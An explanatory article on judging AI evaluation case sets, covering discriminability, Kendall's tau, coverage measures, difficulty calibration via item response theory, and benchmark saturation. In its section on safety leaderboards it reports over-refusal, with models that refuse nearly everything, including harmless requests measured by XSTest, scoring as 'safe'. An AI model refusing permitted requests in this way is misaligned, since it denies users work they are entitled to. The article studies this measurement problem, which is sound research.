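# Discriminability, ranking consistency and difficulty calibration: what makes a good set of AI evaluation cases

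## What an evaluation case set is and what it has to do

An evaluation case set is a collection of inputs for testing AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Each input comes with a rule for scoring the answer, and the two together form a case, which psychometrics, the science of mental and educational testing, calls an item. A tester runs several models on the whole set and gets one score per model. A case set becomes a benchmark when someone publishes it with its scoring method and other researchers adopt it as a shared way of comparing models. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues note in *BetterBench* that researchers also use benchmarks to track progress and find weaknesses, and that policymakers build them into schemes for outside testing.

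The scores from a poor case set look just like the scores from a good one. The cases may be so easy that every model passes, or an error in the answer key may cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Four properties help a tester judge a set. Coverage is how fully and evenly the cases span the situations that the set should represent. Difficulty calibration means avoiding cases that nearly all the models of interest pass or nearly all fail. Discriminability is how well the cases separate stronger models from weaker ones. Ranking consistency is how far the order of the models stays the same when the cases, the runs or the benchmark change, or how closely it matches an order fixed beforehand. A tester judges coverage from the content of the cases and the other three properties from tables of scores.

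### The table of models and cases

In such a table, each column is a model, each row is a case, and each cell holds that model's score on that case. The simplest scores are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and put the pass/fail results in tables of this kind. They sampled 1,000 cases from any benchmark that had more. Cells can also hold graded marks, such as a mark out of 100 from a judge model, which is a language model that scores other models' answers.

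Suppose earlier evidence ranks four models A, B, C, D, from strongest to weakest, and a tester runs them on six pass/fail cases.

| Case | A | B | C | D | Success rate (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | |

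The column totals are 4, 3, 2 and 2, so A ranks first, B second, and C and D tie. The average of each row is the success rate p, the share of the model panel (the models the tester runs to judge the cases) that passes the case. A low p means the case is hard.

A tester can also use the table to compare capability tiers, which are groups of models assumed beforehand to be about equally strong. If A and B form an upper tier and C and D a lower one, the tier averages are 3.5 and 2, a clear gap. If each model is its own tier, the set fails to separate the bottom two. The tester needs evidence for the tiers from outside the table, because tiers based on these totals would automatically agree with them.

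Case 5 alone produces the tie between C and D. It is an inversion, in which the supposedly weakest model passes and the three stronger ones fail. Without it the totals are 4, 3, 2 and 1, in the expected order, so one case in six was enough to hide the gap between C and D. Success rates would not have exposed the inversion, because cases 4 and 5 both have a p of 0.25 and differ only in which model passed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should publish results case by case, and they recommend flagging items like this, whose scores have a weak or negative relation to performance on the rest of the benchmark.

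A flag is only a reason to examine the case. The answer key of case 5 may be wrong, D may have seen the question in training, D may have guessed correctly, or D may be better at something that the other cases leave out. The numbers are the same in all of these situations. A tester who deletes case 5 merely because it contradicts the expected order ensures that the final ranking will match that order.

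### Kendall's tau

Comparing rankings calls for a measure of how far they agree. The usual one is Kendall's tau, after Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*. It works on pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead and discordant if they put different models ahead. Then

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs).

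Four models, A to D, form six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The rankings ABCD and ABDC agree on the order of every pair except CD, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give a tau of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. The share of pairs on which two rankings agree is (tau + 1) / 2, so a tau of 0.7 means they agree on 85% of the pairs.

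A high tau is weak evidence when there are few models. Kendall worked out how large a value chance can produce by comparing one ranking with every possible ranking. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders. Compared with the order ABCD, one of these has a tau of 1 and three have a tau of 0.67, so a random order reaches 0.67 or higher one time in six.

Small pass/fail sets also produce many ties, and tau depends on how the formula handles them. In the six-case table, C and D have equal totals, so their pair is neither concordant nor discordant. The formula above drops the tied pair and gives a tau of 5/5 against the expected order, a perfect score even though the set does not separate C from D. Dividing by all six pairs instead gives 5/6, or 0.83. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties and gives 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. A reported tau is therefore hard to interpret without knowing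 which version the evaluators used.

*A few good topics* (Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson, 2009), a study of search-engine evaluation, gives a reason to compare rankings rather than correlate scores. Testers measure systems to decide whether one is better than another, and that decision depends on the order. However, tau ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose four models have true scores of 80, 60, 40 and 39. Swapping the last two is a trivial mistake and swapping the first two is a serious one, but tau is 0.67 in both cases. Guiver et al. also tried a weighted error rate, which adds up the true gaps of all discordant pairs and divides by the sum of all gaps. For these scores, it is 0.007 for the trivial swap and 0.14 for the serious one.

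### Three uses of one set

Testers use case sets to rank models, to decide whether a model clears a fixed bar, and to diagnose weaknesses. Educators have long distinguished between the first two uses. *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), an essay by the testing scholar James Popham, traces the distinction to the psychologist Robert Glaser. During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each with earlier trainees, which suited a service that had to fill limited places with the best applicants. He later worked on teaching materials that their makers revised until nearly every student learned the content. Nearly every student then scored close to the maximum, so comparing students became meaningless even though the teaching had succeeded.

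In 1963, Glaser proposed reading a score against a defined body of skill or knowledge. Popham illustrates this with a test sampled from a list of 250 hard-to-spell words. A pupil who spells 90 percent of the test words correctly has mastered about 90 percent of the list, whether that score is at the 98th percentile of the class or the 30th. Popham insists that the difference between measuring mastery and comparing pupils lies in how people interpret the score, not in the test. The same holds for AI evaluation, where one table of scores can support both a ranking and a pass/fail decision.

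It may not support them equally well, though, because cases that have no effect on the ranking can still decide whether a model clears a bar. Cases 1 and 6 in the small table add the same amount to every column, so dropping them leaves the ranking unchanged. But dropping them also raises A's result from four out of six (67%) to three out of four (75%), which turns a fail into a pass if the bar is 70%.

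Some writers on educational testing concluded that questions everybody passes are harmless in tests scored against a fixed standard. Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, objected that they were judging a question by the statistics of one sample of test takers. The objection also applies to AI evaluation. All four models pass case 1, but a weaker fifth model might fail it, and a tester who wants to catch such a model needs the case.

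Diagnosing a model's weaknesses depends on the rows. C and D both have a total of 2, but C passed cases 1 and 2 while D passed cases 1 and 5. Fixing either model requires knowing which kinds of situation it fails in. That takes several cases of each kind, because one failure may be bad luck.

The four properties matter unequally for these purposes:

- Coverage matters most for the fixed bar and for diagnosis. A score of 90 percent describes a whole domain only if the cases represent that domain, and no weakness will show up in a situation that no case contains.
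- Difficulty calibration mainly serves ranking, since models that all pass or all fail end up tied. For a fixed bar a near-perfect score can be exactly the result that the tester hoped for.
- Discriminability serves ranking across the whole range of models. It also serves the fixed bar, but there the separation that counts is between models just above the bar and models just below it.
- Ranking consistency serves ranking alone. A pass/fail decision needs a stability of its own: the same model should clear the bar again on a fresh set of comparable cases.

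### Origins in schools and search engines

Most of these ideas are much older than language models. Alfred Binet, who introduced the intelligence test, and his collaborator Theodore Simon brought in the idea of using plots of children's performance against age to develop a test, as Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025) recount in *The History of Educational Measurement*. Item analysis, the practice of computing statistics for each question separately, grew out of such early work.

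By the early 1950s testers could do much of it with a look-up table. Fan (1952), in *Note on Construction of an Item Analysis Table*, described a table that converted the proportions of correct answers among the top and bottom 27 percent of test takers into an index of difficulty and an index of discrimination. Findley (1954), in *A Rationale for Evaluation of Item Discrimination Statistics*, gave a mathematical justification for a simpler measure, the difference between the upper and lower groups' results. Jackson (1952), in *An Item Analysis Technique Based Upon Adjacent Group Differences*, considered examiners who assign letter grades and so, like evaluators who sort AI models into capability tiers, care more about telling neighbouring groups apart than about ranking the members of each group.

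The idea of ranking consistency also comes from research on search engines. There the columns are retrieval systems, the rows are topics (search requests), and each system's result is its average over all the topics. Judging which documents are relevant to a topic takes a lot of human labour, so researchers wanted to know how few topics they could use. In 1976 Karen Sparck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen thought that fewer than 75 topics were of little use and that 1,000 were sometimes necessary. Buckley and Voorhees (2000), in *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability*, tested such rules of thumb on data and supported using at least 25 topics, preferably 50. They also found that precision at 30 documents, the share of relevant documents among the first 30 results, had about twice the error rate of average precision, which takes the whole ranked list into account.

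Two years later, the same researchers estimated how likely a different set of topics of the same size is to lead to a different conclusion about two systems, a question that applies to any case set. In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, Voorhees and Buckley (2002) measured this directly for sets of up to 25 topics and extrapolated to larger ones. The error rates were higher than they had expected. Sakai (2007), in *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*, considered their procedure somewhat ad hoc and replaced it with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data. Sakai used these samples to estimate how large a difference between two systems must be before a tester can trust it at a given confidence level. The results broadly agreed with those of the older method.

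AI evaluation has been slow to adopt this practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a review of 445 benchmark articles from 2018 to 2024, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Frameworks published in 2026 apply the older methods to language models. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores published benchmarks on ranking consistency, discriminability and inversions. *GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns all four properties into five numerical gates that a newly generated set must pass.

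The transfer is not perfect, because an AI evaluation often has many cases and few test takers. In a panel of four models, the 27 percent groups of 1952 would contain one model each. Larger panels help less than their size suggests, since many of the models are closely related. Desai and her colleagues therefore resampled whole model families instead of single models when they calculated the uncertainty of their results.

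### Validity

A set can have all four properties and still measure the wrong thing. In psychometrics, the construct is the ability or behaviour a test is meant to measure, and validity is the degree to which the scores reflect it. Jiang and colleagues trace the modern idea of construct validity to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl and argue that the idea applies directly to AI.

A tester could relabel the six cases in the small table from arithmetic to honesty or medical advice without changing any success rate, gap between models or tau. These statistics therefore cannot establish that the set measures the construct it is meant to measure.

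Desai and colleagues found a likely real example in BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias. BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks in their collection than like the other bias benchmarks, and they suggest that the score may measure reasoning. Commercial developers often report BBQ as their only bias benchmark, so it matters if the score measures the wrong thing. The evidence justifies a closer look at BBQ but is not conclusive. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlate only weakly with one another, perhaps because their makers mean different things by the concept, which makes it harder to say what a proper measure of bias should correlate with.

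Their results for capability benchmarks cast doubt on treating ranking consistency as a sign of validity. Rankings on benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same ability. In some cases, rankings agreed more between benchmarks that shared a format, such as the way of scoring answers, than between benchmarks that shared a concept. If a new reasoning benchmark ranks models as existing ones do, the agreement may therefore be due to general capability or the format rather than to reasoning ability specifically.

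Evidence for validity has to come from elsewhere. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, lists three kinds that measurement specialists look for. Content validity concerns whether the cases cover the whole construct or only the part that is easy to measure. Criterion validity concerns whether scores correlate with an outside sign of the construct, such as performance in actual use. The third kind is correlation with other measures, which should be high for related constructs and low for unrelated ones.

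Few benchmark makers supply all this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), the review of 445 benchmarks mentioned above, found that about half the articles discussed validity, that definitions of the construct were often missing or contested, and that nearly every article had at least one weakness.

Of the four properties, coverage is the closest to validity, because it concerns the content of the cases and overlaps with content validity. But a tester can only check coverage against a list of situations someone has drawn up. A set spread evenly over that list would pass the check even if the list omitted half of the construct or the scoring rule rewarded the wrong behaviour.

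## Coverage of the situations that matter

To measure coverage, a tester first chooses the axes along which situations vary, such as the topic of a request or the mood of the user, and divides each axis into categories. The tester then labels every case on every axis and compares the number of cases in each category with a target. Choosing the axes takes judgement about which differences between situations could change a model's behaviour.

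### Normalised entropy

If the target is an even spread, the usual measure is entropy, H = −Σ q log q, where q is a category's share of the cases and the sum runs over all categories that contain any. H reaches its maximum, log K, when all K categories on the axis hold the same number of cases. Dividing by this maximum gives

normalised entropy = H / log K,

which is 0 when every case falls in one category and 1 when the spread is perfectly even.

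A set of 100 cases for a customer-service assistant might label each user's mood as calm, confused, angry or distressed. With 25 cases of each mood, H equals log 4 and normalised entropy is 1. With 70 calm users and 10 of each other mood, H is 0.94 and log 4 is 1.39 (in natural logarithms), so normalised entropy is 0.68.

A set can score high even if its cases are unevenly spread or miss a category. A split of 55, 15, 15 and 15 scores 0.85. On an axis with ten categories, a set that omits one and spreads its cases evenly over the other nine scores 0.95. Coarser categories also raise the score. If the tester merges the three troubled moods into one, the lopsided set becomes 70 against 30 and its score rises from 0.68 to 0.88, although the cases are the same.

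Entropy can only measure distance from an even spread. To measure distance from any target, a tester can halve the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and target shares. The result is the share of cases that would have to change category to meet the target. In the lopsided set, 45% of cases would have to change category to reach an even spread.

### GrowLoop's diversity score

Lin and colleagues use such counts in GrowLoop, which they applied to testing how human-like a chatbot's replies are. Each of their 500 cases is a conversation that ends with a message the chatbot must answer. They score the set's coverage, which they call diversity, on eight axes: trap type (10 categories), fine scenario (20), coarse scenario (10), number of turns (5), challenge type (7), and the user persona's profession (8), age (4) and gender (3). A trap is a feature of the conversation that tempts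 the model into a particular mistake, such as claiming to have physical sensations.

Each axis gets a subscore with four ingredients:

- breadth, meaning how many of the categories occur
- the Gini–Simpson index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, or the chance that two randomly drawn cases fall in different categories (0.75 for the even mood set and 0.48 for the lopsided one)
- a penalty if the largest category takes too big a share, with a limit of 1/K plus a margin, so that no trap type should exceed 25% of the cases
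- a minimum-category requirement.

The diversity score is the unweighted average of the eight subscores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The finished set scored 72.3, above the 55 that GrowLoop requires. Normalised entropy averaged 0.97 across the four axes that Lin and colleagues treat as core (scenario, trap, challenge and persona).

The composite also includes axes with less even coverage. Among personas with a recognisable age, 61.6% are between 20 and 39, and the age distribution has a normalised entropy of about 0.79. The choice of axes also affects the composite, because all eight count equally. Scenario accounts for two subscores and persona for three, so five of the eight describe the setting and the user, and only two describe what the case tests.

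The score also treats each axis separately, so it doesn't detect missing combinations. Suppose half the cases for the customer-service assistant pair angry users with billing questions and the other half pair calm users with technical ones. Both axes are even, but no case has an angry user with a technical question. Larger sets also miss combinations. GrowLoop's trap types, fine scenarios and challenge types alone allow 1,400, so a set of 500 cases can't include them all.

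### Fixing a case before it is written

Lin and colleagues found that a language model writing test conversations freely tends to repeat common patterns. The conversations look varied but test similar abilities. GrowLoop therefore fills in a specification with 14 fields before it writes a case.

| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Context | scene, topic, the AI's role for the user, social expectations |
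| User | persona, intent, emotional state |
| Conversation | kind of ambiguity, turn structure |
| Test plan | difficulty, trap, scoring criteria to be tested |
| Cognition (optional) | challenge type, expected kind of failure |

The context and user fields in each specification draw on 1,767 real conversations with an AI, and experts supplied the traps and challenges. A specification might describe a tired nurse chatting in a hospital canteen over six turns, with a trap that invites the chatbot to say it knows what back pain feels like. One AI agent keeps the field values roughly evenly distributed and directs new cases towards scoring criteria that had too little coverage in earlier rounds. A second agent writes the conversation from the specification, and a third reviews it and can return it for revision up to three times.

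This method gives every case its main labels from the start. It also filled gaps left by human experts, who individually tended to use only a few of the ten traps and whose conversations averaged 2.1 turns, against 6.3 for the generated ones. Its weakness is that a label records what the writing agent was asked to produce, so the counts will still look even if a conversation drifts from its specification and the reviewer misses it.

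Quotas are a simpler way to reach a target. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, generate cases in batches, check after each batch which categories are below quota, and request more cases for those.

### Measures that need no labels

Embeddings can reveal nearly identical cases within a category, which labels cannot. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are by treating them as vectors, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

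In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) use embeddings to build new tests of safety and related behaviours. They remove near-duplicates (candidates with a cosine similarity above 0.95), then pick cases one at a time, always taking the highest-scoring candidate that is at least a minimum distance from every case already chosen. They measure a set's diversity by the smallest distance between any two of its cases.

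*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey of training data, describes three other families of measures: distances between texts, clustering, and asking a language model to judge diversity. One distance measure adds up the distances between all pairs, but this total can be higher for a less diverse set. For example, four cases spaced evenly on a line from 0 to 1 have a total distance of 3.3. With two identical cases at each end, the total rises to 4, although the set contains only two distinct cases. The smallest distance between any two cases ranks these sets correctly, at 0.33 and 0, but a single pair of duplicates reduces it to 0 in a set of any size.

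A tester cannot find out what a question set is missing by measuring how far apart its questions are. A thousand history questions can all be far apart and still include nothing on medicine. For example, *LiveRAG* (2025), a benchmark of 895 questions for systems that look up documents before answering, drew all its questions from a limited set of topics. It still had a larger share of distinct word sequences than the popular question sets it was compared with.

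For this reason, *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) treats coverage and diversity as separate parts of content validity, and criticizes earlier work for not distinguishing them. It represents each example both as a text, which an embedding model can compare with others, and as a set of labels. A tester needs the labels to find situations the examples don't cover, and the embeddings to find examples that repeat each other.

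*The Measure of All Measures* proposes metrics for hardness, separability and diversity, and links diversity to whether a benchmark covers enough topics and languages for a developer's use case. By that standard, a set that is diverse enough for one developer can be too narrow for another, such as one whose users write in languages the set doesn't include.

### An even spread or the spread of real use

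The lopsided mood set represents real users better if 70% of them are calm. Whether the target is even coverage or actual use can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A succeeds with 90% of ordinary users and 60% of distressed ones, and model B with 85% and 80%. Weighting the two groups equally puts B ahead, 82.5% to 75%. If only 5% of users are distressed, weighting by use puts A ahead, 88.5% to 84.8%.

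Weighting the average by use estimates how often the model will succeed in practice, which is useful for choosing between two models for a known product. Spreading cases evenly across categories is useful for diagnosis, because every category then has enough cases to reveal a weakness. It also helps with rare but serious situations, such as conversations with distressed users, which may deserve more weight than their 5% share of use. A random sample of 100 real conversations would contain about five such users, too few to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 80%.

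A tester can have both by collecting an even set and applying the usage weights when calculating the average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends this correction wherever feasible, with weights taken from usage logs. In its mathematical model, some regions of the task space are larger than others. An even benchmark counts each region once, but users encounter the larger regions more often. Under the model's baseline assumptions, the average error variance that users face is twice what the benchmark indicates. This factor of two is derived from the model rather than measured, and real benchmarks can err in either direction. In the example above, the even average understates the performance of both A and B.

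Usage weights can mislead because people may bring different tasks to different models. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with two writing assistants. Both succeed on 90% of routine tasks, but the better one succeeds on 70% of difficult tasks and the weaker one on 30%. Users learn this, so by the second round eight in nine tasks given to the better model are difficult, compared with one in nine for the weaker model. As a result, the better model succeeds on 72% of its tasks and the weaker one on 83%. The order may not reverse like this in practice, but a tester who compares models should apply the same weights to all of them.

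A single average hides differences between categories, however they are weighted. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) gives the example of a model that scores 90% in microbiology and 50% in plant biology, whose average describes neither. It proposes a measure, Harmony, that is high when a model performs about equally well across subdomains. Low Harmony is a good reason to publish the scores by category but a poor reason to change the cases, since the model may really be worse at plant biology.

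### Different labels, same ability

Equal numbers of cases under each label show that the labels vary, but a tester can only tell whether the cases test different abilities by looking at how models perform on them.

Item factor analysis does this by finding groups of cases that the same models tend to pass or fail together. Jiang and colleagues applied it to the results of 72 models on 1,000 cases from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects. The four main groups seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation or recall of specialist knowledge, and cases from the same subject often differed widely in how they related to the groups. A quota by subject could therefore produce a set that has equal numbers of physics and psychology questions but mostly tests recall. The group names are tentative, because GPT-5 proposed them and the researchers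 then revised them, but the spread within subjects does not depend on the names.

The same analysis exposed a problem in a set of 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animals fear which. The puzzles formed three groups, which differed in their correct answers. Models apparently passed some puzzles by favouring certain animals, perhaps choosing "wolf" because wolves are a common-sense thing to fear. Labels for topic or difficulty would not have revealed this.

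GrowLoop's results also show that evenly distributed labels don't guarantee cases that rank models as expected. Lin and colleagues tested a version without the reviewer or the feedback from earlier rounds, keeping only the monitoring of diversity between batches. Normalised entropy was 0.95, almost as high as in the full system. But the average Kendall's tau between each case's ranking of four models and the expected order was only 0.42, compared with 0.71 for the full system.

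### When an average mixes two behaviours

Wider coverage can even make a score worse if the tester averages behaviours that do not belong together. Deniz and colleagues found an example in aiXamine, a safety leaderboard they helped to build. Its safety score averages nine tests. Seven check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two check the model's output with content-moderation classifiers, which are programs that flag harmful language.

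For comparison, the researchers generated 1,768 new harmful prompts, some based on documented AI incidents and others reworded variants, and measured how often each model refused or answered safely. The leaderboard's ranking had almost no relation to the ranking on these prompts (Kendall's tau of −0.016, 95% confidence interval −0.394 to 0.360). Ranking the models by their average on the seven refusal tests alone gave a tau of 0.670 (interval 0.478 to 0.841). Deniz and colleagues call the problem construct mixing.

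Their explanation is that the two kinds of test reward opposite habits. Models that are quick to refuse produce little text for the classifiers to score and do badly on moderation. The Qwen 3.5 models responded safely to 98–99% of the new prompts but scored about 42% on one of the moderation tests. GPT-4o and other models that answer at length did well on moderation and badly on refusal.

The explanation is incomplete. A short refusal should contain nothing for a harm classifier to flag, so the low scores may come from how the leaderboard handles brief answers. The evidence that the two kinds of test rank models in opposite orders is also weak. The tau between the moderation average and the new test was −0.121, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it was about zero when the researchers analysed the incident-based prompts and the variants separately.

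Unrelated tests can still distort a ranking if their scores vary more than those of the other tests. The best and worst models on the leaderboard are only 14 points apart in safety. A model that scores 42% instead of 100% on one of the nine tests loses more than six points from its average. Equal weights therefore did not give the tests equal influence on the ranking.

Much of the effect comes from one model family. The five Qwen 3.5 models hold the bottom five places of 24 on the leaderboard, but all rank in the top seven on the new test. In the published scores for the 24 models, tau is about −0.10 with the Qwen models and 0.26 without them.

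The researchers checked HELM Safety, an independent leaderboard that shares ten models with their panel, and concluded that construct mixing occurs there too. The results only partly support this. HELM Safety has no moderation tests, and its overall average agreed with the new test at a tau of 0.600. Keeping only the tests classed as refusal lowered the agreement to 0.511, whereas the same step had raised it on aiXamine. On these ten models, which include none from the Qwen family, even aiXamine's mixed average reached 0.467.

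XSTest, one part of HELM Safety, does fit the argument. Deniz and colleagues describe it as a test of over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, and it had a tau of −0.511 with the new test. A model that refuses nearly everything looks safe on harmful prompts but does poorly on harmless ones, so averaging the two scores hides both results.

The new test is itself a refusal test, so the older refusal tests were always likely to agree with it best. The finding supports reporting the two behaviours separately, as Deniz and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't justify dropping moderation tests, since a company may well care about harmful language in a model's output. Before averaging results across groups of cases, a tester can rank the models on each group and check whether the rankings agree.

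Mixing can also occur within a single benchmark. Ai2, a research institute, used a method called BenchMIRT to separate safety from general reasoning in the results of 100 open-weight models. HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, includes questions about copyright, such as requests for the lyrics of a famous song. These were much less closely related to safety than other questions. Ai2 does not regard this as a flaw, but it means that a model's HarmBench score depends partly on how it treats song lyrics and is not purely a measure of how it handles dangerous requests.

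## How hard the cases should be

If all models pass a case or all fail it, the case contributes nothing to a comparison of them, even if it represents an important situation. How much a case can contribute depends on its success rate p.

### Why the middle is best

A pass/fail case separates two models when one passes and the other fails. If k of n models pass, the case separates k(n − k) pairs. In a panel of 100 models, a case that 50 pass separates 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs, a case that 90 pass separates 900, and a case that 99 pass separates 99. Dividing k(n − k) by n² gives p(1 − p), the variance of the pass/fail results, where p is the fraction of models that pass. The variance is 0.25 when half the models pass, 0.09 when 10% or 90% pass, and zero when none or all pass.

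In the six-case table, case 3 separates four of the six pairs of models, cases 2, 4 and 5 separate three each, and cases 1 and 6 separate none. Case 5, the inversion, separates its three pairs in the wrong direction, but the variance does not reflect the direction.

A mid-range p makes it possible for a case to separate models but doesn't guarantee it, because a p of 0.5 can also come from luck. Suppose every model in the panel passes a case on half of its runs, at random. One run per model gives a p of about 0.5 and a variance near the maximum, even though the models are equally good at the case. A second run would divide them differently.

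A case's pass rate, p, is unreliable when measured on a small panel of models. If 80% of all comparable models would pass a case, four models drawn at random will all pass it 41% of the time, and the tester may then discard it as too easy. With ten models, the chance that all pass falls to 11%.

The difficulty an author intended for a case is a poor substitute for measured difficulty. In BenchBench, where language models write the cases, Zheng and colleagues set quotas for five levels of difficulty, from simple recall to long chains of reasoning. Eight models wrote computer-science questions in English under these quotas. The panel still averaged between 85% and 91% on each model's questions with checkable answers.

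### Item response theory

A success rate describes a case and a panel together, so every p rises when a tester switches to a stronger panel. Item response theory, a framework from psychometrics, separates the two. It places models and cases on one scale, with an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each case. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes a case is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

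A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the case passes half the time. The case's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability of passing, P, rises with ability.

The theory also has a measure of how much a case helps to pin down a model's ability, called information. It is the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the result. A steep slope helps, because a small difference in ability then makes a large difference to the chance of passing, and variance hurts, because it is noise. The slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so

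information = (aP(1 − P))² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P).

The product from the variance argument returns, this time for a single model's chance of passing. Information peaks at a²/4, when P is 0.5. With an a of 1.5, it falls off as follows:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of passing | Share of peak information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 82% | 60% |
| 2 | 95% | 18% |
| 3 | 99% | 4% |

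Cases that are too hard lose information at the same rate as cases that are too easy. Information adds up across cases, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred perfectly matched cases with an a of 1.5 give a standard error of 0.13. A hundred cases with the same a that are two units too easy give 0.31, and it would take about 550 of them to reach 0.13.

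Matching difficulty to ability matters even more for cases with high discrimination. Doubling the discrimination a from 1.5 to 3 quadruples a case's peak information, but when difficulty and ability are two units apart, a case with a = 3 provides only about a fifth as much information as one with a = 1.5.

Guessing moves the best success rate upwards. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing passes 25% of the time, so the curve has to start from a floor c of 0.25:

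P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The information then becomes a²(P − c)²(1 − P) / ((1 − c)²P), which peaks when P equals (1 + √(1 + 8c)) / 4, or about 68% for four-option questions. At that point the model solves 58% of the questions and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly. At a success rate of 30%, more than three quarters of the passes are lucky guesses, and the information is only 7% of its peak. Even at its peak, a four-option question gives only 62% of the maximum information from an equally discriminating question that can't be guessed.

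*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 12 models and 41,871 cases from 11 benchmarks. Its version adds a fourth parameter, feasibility, the highest success rate any model can reach on a case. The hardest cases rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models had abilities well above 3.0. When a is 1.5, a two-unit gap between ability and difficulty leaves at most 18% of the peak information. The strong models in the study, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, are now old, and the gap is presumably larger for current ones.

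However, 12 models are too few to tell reliably whether a case is very hard or flawed. If the best models fail a case, the fitting procedure can assign it either a high difficulty or a low feasibility. The shortage of very hard cases may arise partly because the procedure gave some of them a low feasibility instead. The theory also assumes that performance on every case depends on a single ability. This is doubtful for a mixed set such as MMLU-Pro, because Jiang and colleagues found that its cases fall into four main groups.

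### The average of the set

Testers often give one difficulty figure for a whole set of cases. GrowLoop's difficulty gate, for instance, is a band from 60 to 75. Such a figure can hide useless cases. Cases 1 and 6 of the small table have an average success rate of 50%, which seems ideal, but they separate no models. Two cases like case 3 have the same average, and each separates four pairs of models.

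The relation between the two levels is exact:

average of p(1 − p) = m(1 − m) − variance of p across cases,

where m is the average success rate of the set. For the six cases, m is 0.46, so the first term is 0.25. The success rates have a variance of 0.11, which leaves an average of 0.14. A set with a mid-range average can have anything from the maximum down to zero, depending on how widely the success rates of its cases are scattered.

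Every case should have a p of 0.5 when the models are close together in ability, but the cases should vary in difficulty when the models are far apart. Six copies of case 3 would give A and B six points each and C and D none, leaving two ties. Cases 2, 3 and 4 alone give totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and separate all four models, because each case divides the ranking at a different place.

In item response theory, spreading out the difficulty of cases makes estimates more precise for the strongest and weakest models and less precise for those in the middle. Suppose four models have abilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3, and every case has a discrimination (a) of 1.5. If every case has a difficulty of 0, each provides 60% of its peak information about the middle two models and 4% about the outer two. If the cases are divided equally among difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, the average rises to 21% for the outer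 models and falls to 41% for the middle ones.

The right distribution of difficulty therefore depends on the decision. To choose between two leading models, a tester needs cases close to their level. Testing models against a fixed bar requires cases around that bar, and comparing a mix of small and large models requires cases that cover the whole range. Tracking progress over several years takes the widest spread. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI reports that its study of whether progress had sped up was limited by the supply of benchmarks that span enough model releases. This advice doesn't apply to sets that every acceptable model should pass, such as basic safety checks, which are easy on purpose.

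### Saturation and headroom

Difficulty calibration goes out of date because models improve while the cases stay the same. If a model's ability starts equal to the difficulty of a set of cases and each new version gains one unit of ability, the cases provide 60%, then 18%, then 4% of their peak information. Eventually the set reaches saturation, when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

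Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, measured how far published benchmarks are from that point. They collected the scores that developers reported for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026 and kept 158 of 416 candidate benchmarks, dropping those with scores for fewer than three models. Their measure of remaining headroom combines two parts:

headroom = 0.8S + 0.2D

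S = 1 − Σ(score × θ) / Σθ

D = max(0, 1 − (average score + 30k)).

Scores run from 0 to 1. θ is an estimate of a model's strength, based mainly on how often it beats other models on all the other benchmarks, so a benchmark doesn't influence the weights used to judge it. S is the share of marks that the models still miss, with more weight on stronger models. D is a forecast of S 30 days ahead, where k is the average daily rise in scores. If scores are falling, perhaps because weaker models have joined, D equals S.

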